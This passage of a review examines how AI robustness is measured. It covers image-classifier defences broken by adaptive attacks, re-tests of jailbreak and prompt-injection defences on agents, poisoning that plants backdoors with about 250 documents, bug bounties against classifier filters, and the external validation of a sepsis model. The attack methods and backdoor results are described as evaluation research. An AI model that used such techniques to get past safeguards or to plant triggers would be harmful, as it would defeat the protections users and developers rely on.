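Many of the other defences researchers proposed seemed to work because they broke the attack's search method. In the ten-patient model from the first section, for example, patient 6 is ill and has a reading of 52, and the model flags readings of 50 or more. Changing the reading by a tenth of a point doesn't change the answer, so an attack that relies on the slope, or gradient, fails. But lowering the reading by 3 points makes the model miss the illness. An image defence can block this kind of attack in the same way by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the image reaches the classifier. Altered images can still fool the classifier, but the attack can no longer use the gradient to find them.

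An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it by keeping it when checking the classifier's answer but leaving it out when calculating which way to move the pixels. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used this and similar techniques in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Their attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

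The broken defences had passed tests in which the attackers did not take the defence into account. Athalye and colleagues say that an adaptive attack must be designed after the defence is fully specified, and that if the developer then changes the defence, the attacker must start again with knowledge of the new version. They compare the final adaptive attack to test data held back from training a model. A developer who adjusts a defence until the known attacks fail has, in effect, trained on the test data.

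They also recommended a stricter way of combining attacks. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 images and a second attack fools it on a different 30. Reporting either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%. But a real attacker can try both on every image, so the correct figure is 40%.

Designers later began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although most of the designers had reported adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked on every defence. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each needs careful tuning to its target. Designers also have little reason to keep trying once their own attack fails, because they already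 have a publishable result.

### A standard test and its record

AutoAttack is meant to make it harder to test a defence too weakly. It runs a fixed set of four attacks, some using the model's gradient and others only querying the model, with no settings for the tester to choose. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack and cites a large study in which it gave a more accurate estimate of robustness than the original publication for almost every defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard.

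RobustBench uses a fixed set of attacks, which seems to conflict with the conclusion of Tramèr and colleagues. It argues that adaptive tests are slow and not standardised, and that a fixed test is mostly accurate if the leaderboard excludes models that are hard to test, such as those whose gradients are zero. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

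The best result on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 came from a 2024 model. It classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 73.71% when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255.

The second entry added a processing step to what appears to be the same network. AutoAttack put its robust accuracy at 75.28%, which would have made it the best. An attack adapted to the added step, using the technique from 2018, reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the step. AutoAttack's figure was only about two points too high, which supports RobustBench's case for a fixed test, but the error was large enough to make a change that didn't help look like a record. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) relies on the AutoAttack figures and still lists this entry as the most robust.

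Bunzel mainly examines how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in his comparison average 87.5% on these images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap is due to the better designs of the best ordinary models. When he compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average gap fell from 12.0 points to 7.6. On ImageNet, where the attacker could change each value by only 4 levels, the corresponding gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. A hospital or a car maker would notice losses of that size in daily use, even without any attacks.

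Perfect robustness may not be possible on this test. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, whose model holds the record, studied how robustness grows with network size and the amount of training data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a finding that robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. If so, the best model, which is about 26 points below 100%, is only about 16 points below the achievable maximum.

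The leaderboard score also applies only to this kind of change. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which changing an image's hue and saturation, but not its brightness, could reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the standard setting is unrealistically strong. It reports that simple detectors catch AutoAttack's altered images almost every time, so these attacks would rarely succeed in practice. But AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods by designing attacks to evade them. The objection is more convincing as a warning that a high leaderboard score may be a poor guide to how well a deployed system will withstand the attacks it faces.

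### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers agree that an attack on an image classifier succeeds when the change to the image stays within a set limit and the classifier gives the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models no longer has such a clear test of success, and that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

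Deciding whether a reply is harmful is difficult. Researchers usually use a second language model as the judge, but many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. The judge can also share the defence's weaknesses. Suppose a judge misses one harmful reply in ten, and a developer builds an output filter from a similar model. The filter blocks every harmful reply that the judge would have caught, so the developer reports complete success, but the replies that both models miss still reach the attacker.

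Testers also have to measure how much a defence makes a model less useful to ordinary users, since a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on most safety measures. This is harder for a chatbot than for a classifier, because a classifier has one task with a fixed test set, while people use a chatbot for an open-ended range of tasks. Outside researchers often can't be sure which system they tested, because companies update their models and filters without announcing it.

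Searching for the worst case is also harder for language models than for image models. A short program finds better attacks on image models than any person could, but according to Rando and colleagues, skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, so its defences have to withstand that as well as hostile prompts.

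Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that jailbreaks might be easier to stop than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a model must never output, or to check that it never does. Another is that newer models are plainly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true on average but say that the worst case has barely improved. The distinction matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack can then do more damage.

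They recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study narrow, exactly defined problems, as researchers did with images. Work that demonstrates a real danger can be less exact, if it is clearly presented as such. This advice seems sensible, but the image work also shows its limits. After more than ten years of research on a narrow problem, the best CIFAR-10 model is still wrong on a quarter of attacked images.

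### Twelve defences tested again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier re-tests to language models. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and adapted them to it, using a large computing budget. They checked the successes by hand because automated attacks sometimes learn to score well without succeeding.

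Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, but the new attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test, and RPO, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, failed on 98%. A contest with more than 500 participants also produced successful attacks in every scenario it covered.

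The most detailed results come from AgentDojo, a simulated setting where an agent does office and travel tasks while reading text that an attacker may have planted. The attack success rate is the share of 80 scenarios in which an attack works. The fixed attack uses the same standard text every time, while the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defence in place.

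| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the outside text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 75% |
| Protect AI | separate detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 42% |
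| PIGuard | separate detector | 0% | 71% | 49% | 54% |
| PromptGuard | separate detector | 26% | 94% | 75% | 77% |
| Model Armor | separate detector | 28% | 90% | 56% | 61% |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 66% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack broke the undefended model in three scenarios out of four. A developer who used only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. Successful adaptive attacks typically needed only about 58 queries against the undefended GPT-5 Mini and about 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

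Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences that only alter the prompt, such as Spotlighting, add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results but not all of the GPT-5 Mini results, where Spotlighting reduced successful attacks from about 60 of the 80 scenarios to about 38 without reducing performance on ordinary tasks. The choice of scenarios alone can't explain a difference this large, though the search also varies a lot from one run to the next. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini. They may well be right, but they did not test this.

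The detectors that reduced attacks also blocked a lot of legitimate work. PIGuard did best against Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-5 Mini completed from 72% to 54%. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who are presumably the most common.

On Llama-3.3 70B, an open-weight model, the attack succeeded against the MELON defence in 76% of scenarios when the attacker had no information about the defence. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker had a full description of it.

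The attackers in this study had advantages that a criminal might lack. When attacking detectors, they could see a confidence score after each attempt, and nobody blocked them for sending repeated suspicious messages. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence works at all, not how much it hinders an attacker, so their success rates do not predict how often attacks on a real product will succeed. Some of the success rates also can't be compared across defences, because the researchers tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had chosen.

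The failures of MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers resemble earlier failures of defences for image classifiers. Training a model on a fixed set of attacks protects it against those attacks and little else. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when it included a search for new attacks, and only against the kinds of image changes that the search covered. Nobody has an equally fast and reliable search for language models, so developers can't yet copy the method directly.

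### Agents that plan before they read

Nasr and colleagues left one family of defences out of their automated tests because they expected the attack to fail. In designs such as CaMeL, Tool Filter and IPIGuard, the agent decides what to do before it reads any outside text, so in most of the test scenarios planted text could not change which actions the agent took.

The agent that read a planted e-mail and sent a resignation letter could have fixed its plan when the user asked for an out-of-office reply. That plan might have been to look up the user's travel dates and then switch on the reply. It would not have included sending a letter to the chief executive, and the planted message could not have added that step, however persuasive it was. This protection comes from the system's structure and does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it is closer to the proofs in the last section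 than to a filter.

The drawback is that many useful requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "deal with whatever my landlord is asking for in this e-mail", the right actions depend on what the e-mail contains. The agent must either decline the task or let outside text influence its actions, which brings back the original weakness. Nasr and colleagues say that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. Even with a fixed plan, the content of an action may be open to attack. For instance, a planted message could give the wrong return date, which the agent might put in its reply.

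To test a design that separates planning from reading fairly, Nasr and colleagues suggest choosing scenarios in which the agent's actions depend on what it reads. In scenarios where they don't, an attack success rate of zero would mostly confirm that the developer had built the system as described, which an auditor could check directly by reading the code that separates the two steps.

### How many documents it takes to poison a model

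The attacks described so far do not interfere with the model's training. An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training data, but a large model is trained on so much text that a few bad documents might seem certain to have no effect. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1% would mean planting about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described next.

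Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase.

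The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for a 13-billion-parameter model.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. In one, researchers further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it made little difference whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. The model still refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

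Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to plant documents while the number needed stays about the same. Their evidence supports this only for simple behaviours and for models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Making an agent take a specific harmful action in a specific situation might require more documents.

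After the initial training, developers train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The study's largest gap is that it did not test whether the backdoor survives a realistic version of this later training. Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on the question as inconclusive. In their own tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, at a rate that varied with how they had inserted it.

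Defenders also have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks, because the attacker must plant the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. A filter that removed 99% of poisoned documents would force the attacker to plant 25,000 to be left with 250. But the developer would still have to look for a few hundred documents among hundreds of millions.

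### What a failed attack is worth

Let a be any attack that keeps to the allowed changes, so that a(x) is always in A(x). Then

E_P [ L(f(a(x)), y) ] ≤ AdvRisk(f; P, A)

An experiment measures the system's error rate under the attacks tried, which is a lower bound on its error rate under the worst allowed changes. The record CIFAR-10 model gets at least 26% of images wrong under those worst changes, and a better attack could only raise that figure.

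A successful attack is strong evidence because other people can repeat it. It also remains valid when better attacks appear, at least until the developer changes the system. A failed attack is much harder to interpret. If an attack fails in all 80 randomly sampled scenarios, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would succeed in fewer than 4% of similar ones. Further failures would lower that percentage but would not show whether a different attack would succeed.

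Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do in a defence's favour, including their own tests, is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A report that an attack failed should therefore state what the attackers knew about the defence, how many attempts they made and what they could change.

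## What human red teams and public competitions measure

Skilled people still find attacks on language models that automated searches miss, so developers and governments also recruit people to attack live systems. The organisers list things the system should refuse to do, and often pay anyone who gets it to do them. Somebody usually succeeds, so the useful result is how many hours or attempts it took. A safeguard that takes a specialist several days to break will still stop most people who might misuse the model, at least until the specialist publishes the method.

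### Hours to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has its own experts pose as attackers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of this work. The experts found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden requests almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

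The time needed went up, however. An expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to jailbreak one leading system. Another system, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

The comparison covers only these two systems, which AISI does not name, and only requests about biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend most heavily. AISI often found jailbreaks much faster for other kinds of request, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems. Open-weight models improved less, because anyone who has the weights can easily undo a model's refusal training and switch off any separate filter.

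The factor of 40 is also very uncertain, because the time a search takes depends heavily on luck. If a jailbreak is equally likely to turn up in every hour of searching, one search per system gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 1,600 for the true ratio. The direction of the change is more convincing than its size, because an attack that anyone could look up worked on the older system.

AISI argues that a delay is worth having even if the safeguard eventually fails. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so dangerous capabilities will probably reach poorly defended models sooner or later. Strong safeguards on the most capable models give everyone else some time to prepare.

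Expert hours are harder to interpret when software does part of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert with such a tool can make far more attempts in an hour, so a figure in hours means little without a description of the expert's tools.

### Two trials of one safeguard

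Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published more detail than most developers about human attacks on one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models that filter both prompts and replies. They were trained on examples that another model wrote from a list of rules about what to allow.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a trial with ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 183 people took an active part over two months and spent, by Anthropic's estimate, more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten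 questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, nobody got more than six.

One report looked like a success at first. Sharma and colleagues did not count it because they traced it to a software error that briefly kept sending text to the user after the filter had flagged it. Excluding it is fair if the aim is to judge the filter, but the text would have been just as useful to an attacker.

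The filter in this trial was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. In the paper, Anthropic tested this version only with jailbreaks that a program generated. They succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% of the time against the guarded one. The 3,000 hours of human attacks therefore tested the prototype, while the modest increases in refusals and computation were measured on the later version. This is easy to miss because the paper's abstract gives both results.

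In February 2025 Anthropic put a model with safeguards online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

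Anthropic points out that two features of the demonstration helped the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, though it could normally watch for suspicious users and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

Anthropic's 3,700 hours are not comparable with AISI's 7. AISI counted an expert's time, while Anthropic added up the time of a crowd with very mixed skills, many of whom may have been repeating each other's failures.

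### What a run of failures can show

Suppose each attempt to break a system succeeds with the same probability p, independently of earlier attempts. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they all do, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. After 300 attempts with no successes, the bound is about 1% per attempt.

That sounds reassuring until the attacker gets more than one try. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

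1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A safeguard that withstood 300 tries in a row could still fail against 63% of attackers who make 100 tries each. To be confident that fewer than 1% of these attackers would succeed, the tester would need to see about 30,000 failed tries in a row.

The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which isn't true when attackers learn from their failures. An attacker might fail 300 times over a weekend and then find a wording that works about half the time. Those failures give some idea of how long the search took, but they are almost useless for estimating how well the finished attack works.

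The public demonstration shows that the formula can be far off. After five days, nobody had cleared all eight questions in about 214,000 chats, if the chats were spread evenly over the week. Treating those chats as independent tries gives an upper bound of 1.4 successes per 100,000 chats, or about 1.2 people in the remaining two days, but four people succeeded. By then the participants had spent days learning what got past the earlier questions. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have led people to try harder.

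If every attempt in a red-team exercise or competition fails, that is evidence that other attackers with the same starting knowledge and effort would probably fail too. Someone could still discover a method that makes every later attempt easy, especially if they share it.

### A cheaper filter and a second bounty

Later testers did break the first generation of Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight, and finding them took 27 hours on average. But getting past the filter can make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another.

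Anthropic tried three replacements. The first used one filter to check each reply together with its prompt. Later versions added a first check that takes little compute and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger filter. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model produces it anyway. This check sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter.

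| Filter | Attempts in the bounty | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million attempts | Extra computation (first generation = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and reply read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then larger filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

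The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. If the first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as the filter in the 2025 paper did, the final version adds less than 1%. On the paper's own comparison, the refusal rate fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. This is a smaller drop than the introduction suggests by comparing the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The two intermediate versions refused fewer queries than the final one.

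The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, but about 12% of the time they would produce one or none, so the evidence suggests an improvement but does not establish one.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight questions. This is consistent with up to one universal jailbreak for every 580 hours of similar effort, by the same reasoning as before but with hours in place of tries. Participants in the 2025 public demonstration found one in about 3,700 hours. The newer filter may well be better, but finding no universal jailbreak in a shorter test isn't enough to show that.

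Results also depend on who attacks. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the version with a lightweight check and a larger filter, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. An auditor who saw only the bounty's result would have overestimated that version's robustness, and the final version's clean record comes from the same kind of bounty.

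### Public competitions against agents

Competitions bring in many more attackers and test many systems at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI and several leading developers from 8 March to 6 April 2025. In 44 simulated workplaces, participants tried to make agents break their own rules, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models for prizes worth $171,800. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

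Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. One session can contain many attempts, and only about 3.4% of all attempts, direct and indirect together, succeeded.

Gray Swan later ran a three-week competition on indirect prompt injection alone. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. This rate and the earlier 27.1% can't be used to tell whether agents became more robust between the two competitions. Most of the difference may come from counting attempts, where the earlier competition counted sessions. The tasks also changed, and in most of the later scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign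 of it.

These results are better for comparing models with each other. In the later competition, 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini in all 37. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a science test and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between capability and robustness in the data from the 2025 competition. How a developer trains and defends a model seems to matter more than how capable the model is.

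To make the comparison fair, the organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different people. The order of the models stayed largely the same throughout the competition. But many of the paper's authors work for companies whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the order. For agents that use software tools, the average success rate was 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This narrow interval appears to have been calculated as if every attempt were independent, but a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person found an attack that, with minimal changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the rates might have been noticeably lower. For several models, successes came faster after a certain point, and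 Dziemian and colleagues think this is when someone discovered an attack that others could reuse.

Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5, the strongest model, also transferred best to the other models. The researchers' collection included 44 of these attacks, which succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded against Opus 4.5. An auditor who tests a strong model only with attacks collected from weaker ones will therefore learn very little.

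Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because the attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But a more skilled group with more time might have done better, so the rates don't show the most that attackers could achieve.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, helped to analyse the data. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that such contests are particularly useful for models that already resist the known attacks. CAISI's earlier experiments support this. In January 2025, its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, the simulated office used in the re-tests of defences described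 above. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest. Their best attack succeeded 81% of the time.

### Trying the same agent again and again

CAISI also measured how repeating an attack affects its success rate. It chose five harmful actions, ranging from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one try and 80% with 25 tries.

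If every try had an independent 57% chance, 25 tries would succeed practically always. The shortfall arises because 57% is an average over actions that were easy to induce and others that almost never worked. Let p₁ to pₘ be the success rates per try in m different scenarios. The share of scenarios that the attacker breaks within k tries is on average

(1/m) Σ [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ ]

This is less than the formula gives for the average rate, unless k is 1 or all the rates are equal. Suppose one scenario has a rate of 10% and another a rate of zero. In 100 tries at each, an attacker will almost certainly break the first and never break the second, so the average chance of at least one success is about 50%. Applying the formula to the average rate of 5% gives 99%.

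The same thing happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each try had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten tries and 99% with 100.

Assuming that tries are independent therefore overstates the danger from an attacker who repeats a fixed set of attacks against scenarios of varying difficulty, and understates the danger from one who learns between tries. A developer who wants to know what 100 tries can achieve has to run 100 tries, preferably with people who are allowed to change their approach after each one.

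CAISI's breakdown also shows that an average over different harms can mislead, because it gives the harmless e-mail the same weight as more serious attacks. The attack that made the agent download and run a malicious program succeeded often, and it would give the attacker a way into the user's computer. Attempts to steal the user's files succeeded less often, but a success would do great damage.

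### Figures from the developers

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, which describe the tests they ran on a new model. They choose which tests to run and how to present the results. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that, on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect prompt injections, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures, along with the 15-attempt rates for other models: 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark (the lowest rate for another developer's model), and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

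If the conditions were equal, the differences between developers are large enough to be meaningful. The figures of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 and 0.2% for Opus 5 come from different tests, so the drop does not measure progress. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic used a benchmark drawn from the 2025 competition.

Gray Swan also gives developers the attacks that succeeded against their own models. Training on these attacks is a sensible way to improve a model, but it may make later tests with similar attacks easier to pass. New human attackers reduce this problem. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated its competition several times by August 2026, and has since started a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as developers deploy them.

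Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this result as a possible solution. If the scenarios were a random sample of those that users encounter, the 95% upper bound on the share with a successful attack would be 2.3%, and it would apply only to attackers like the ones in the test.

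OpenAI's *Safety overview* makes a broader claim about jailbreaks, describing GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol on the basis of offline tests and of jailbreak testing by the company and outsiders. The 20.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol can't serve as a baseline for this claim because it measures resistance to indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaks.

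## What happens to systems in use: new settings and real attacks

Hospitals are a good place to see how AI systems perform outside their developers' own tests. A hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, so it can count how many cases a prediction model caught, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

### A sepsis model at other hospitals

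Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare, Epic's documentation gave 0.76 to 0.83. Guessing would score 0.5, so at Michigan the model had at most half of its claimed advantage over guessing. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* adds that the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were right. It therefore missed about 1,700 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis.

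Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to matter to hospitals or patients. In the earlier notation, both the right answer y and the source of the patients had changed. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order can count as a correct prediction without giving the doctor any new information.

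*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC in outside studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The low end is slightly worse than guessing, and the high end matches the top of Epic's own range. A hospital could therefore match Epic's figures, but it could not know in advance whether it would.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 visits at four US health systems that had tuned it. This time the results were consistent with the developer's figures, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The old model, running silently on the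 same patients, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84.

| Health system | AUROC | Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Sepsis visits left out of the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

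The cut-off is a problem here, as it was for the X-ray model that missed nearly all the edema at a new hospital. Michigan needs a cut-off of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, and would catch fewer if it used Emory's cut-off of 37. Some of this difference is expected, since each had tuned its own copy of the model. But the difference means a hospital can't assume a cut-off from someone else's study is safe.

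Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis visits at Michigan. Counting them as missed may be a little harsh, because there is little time to predict sepsis in a patient who arrives with it.

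False alarms are common even with the better model. At the 60% setting, Michigan would have had about 800 correct flags and 5,300 false ones in four months. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model locally before relying on it. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

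Other kinds of model have the same difficulty. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets that reflect changes of setting found in practice, with tumour images from different hospitals and wildlife photographs from different cameras among the examples. Models trained in the standard way did clearly worse in the new settings, and training methods designed for the problem did not close the gap.

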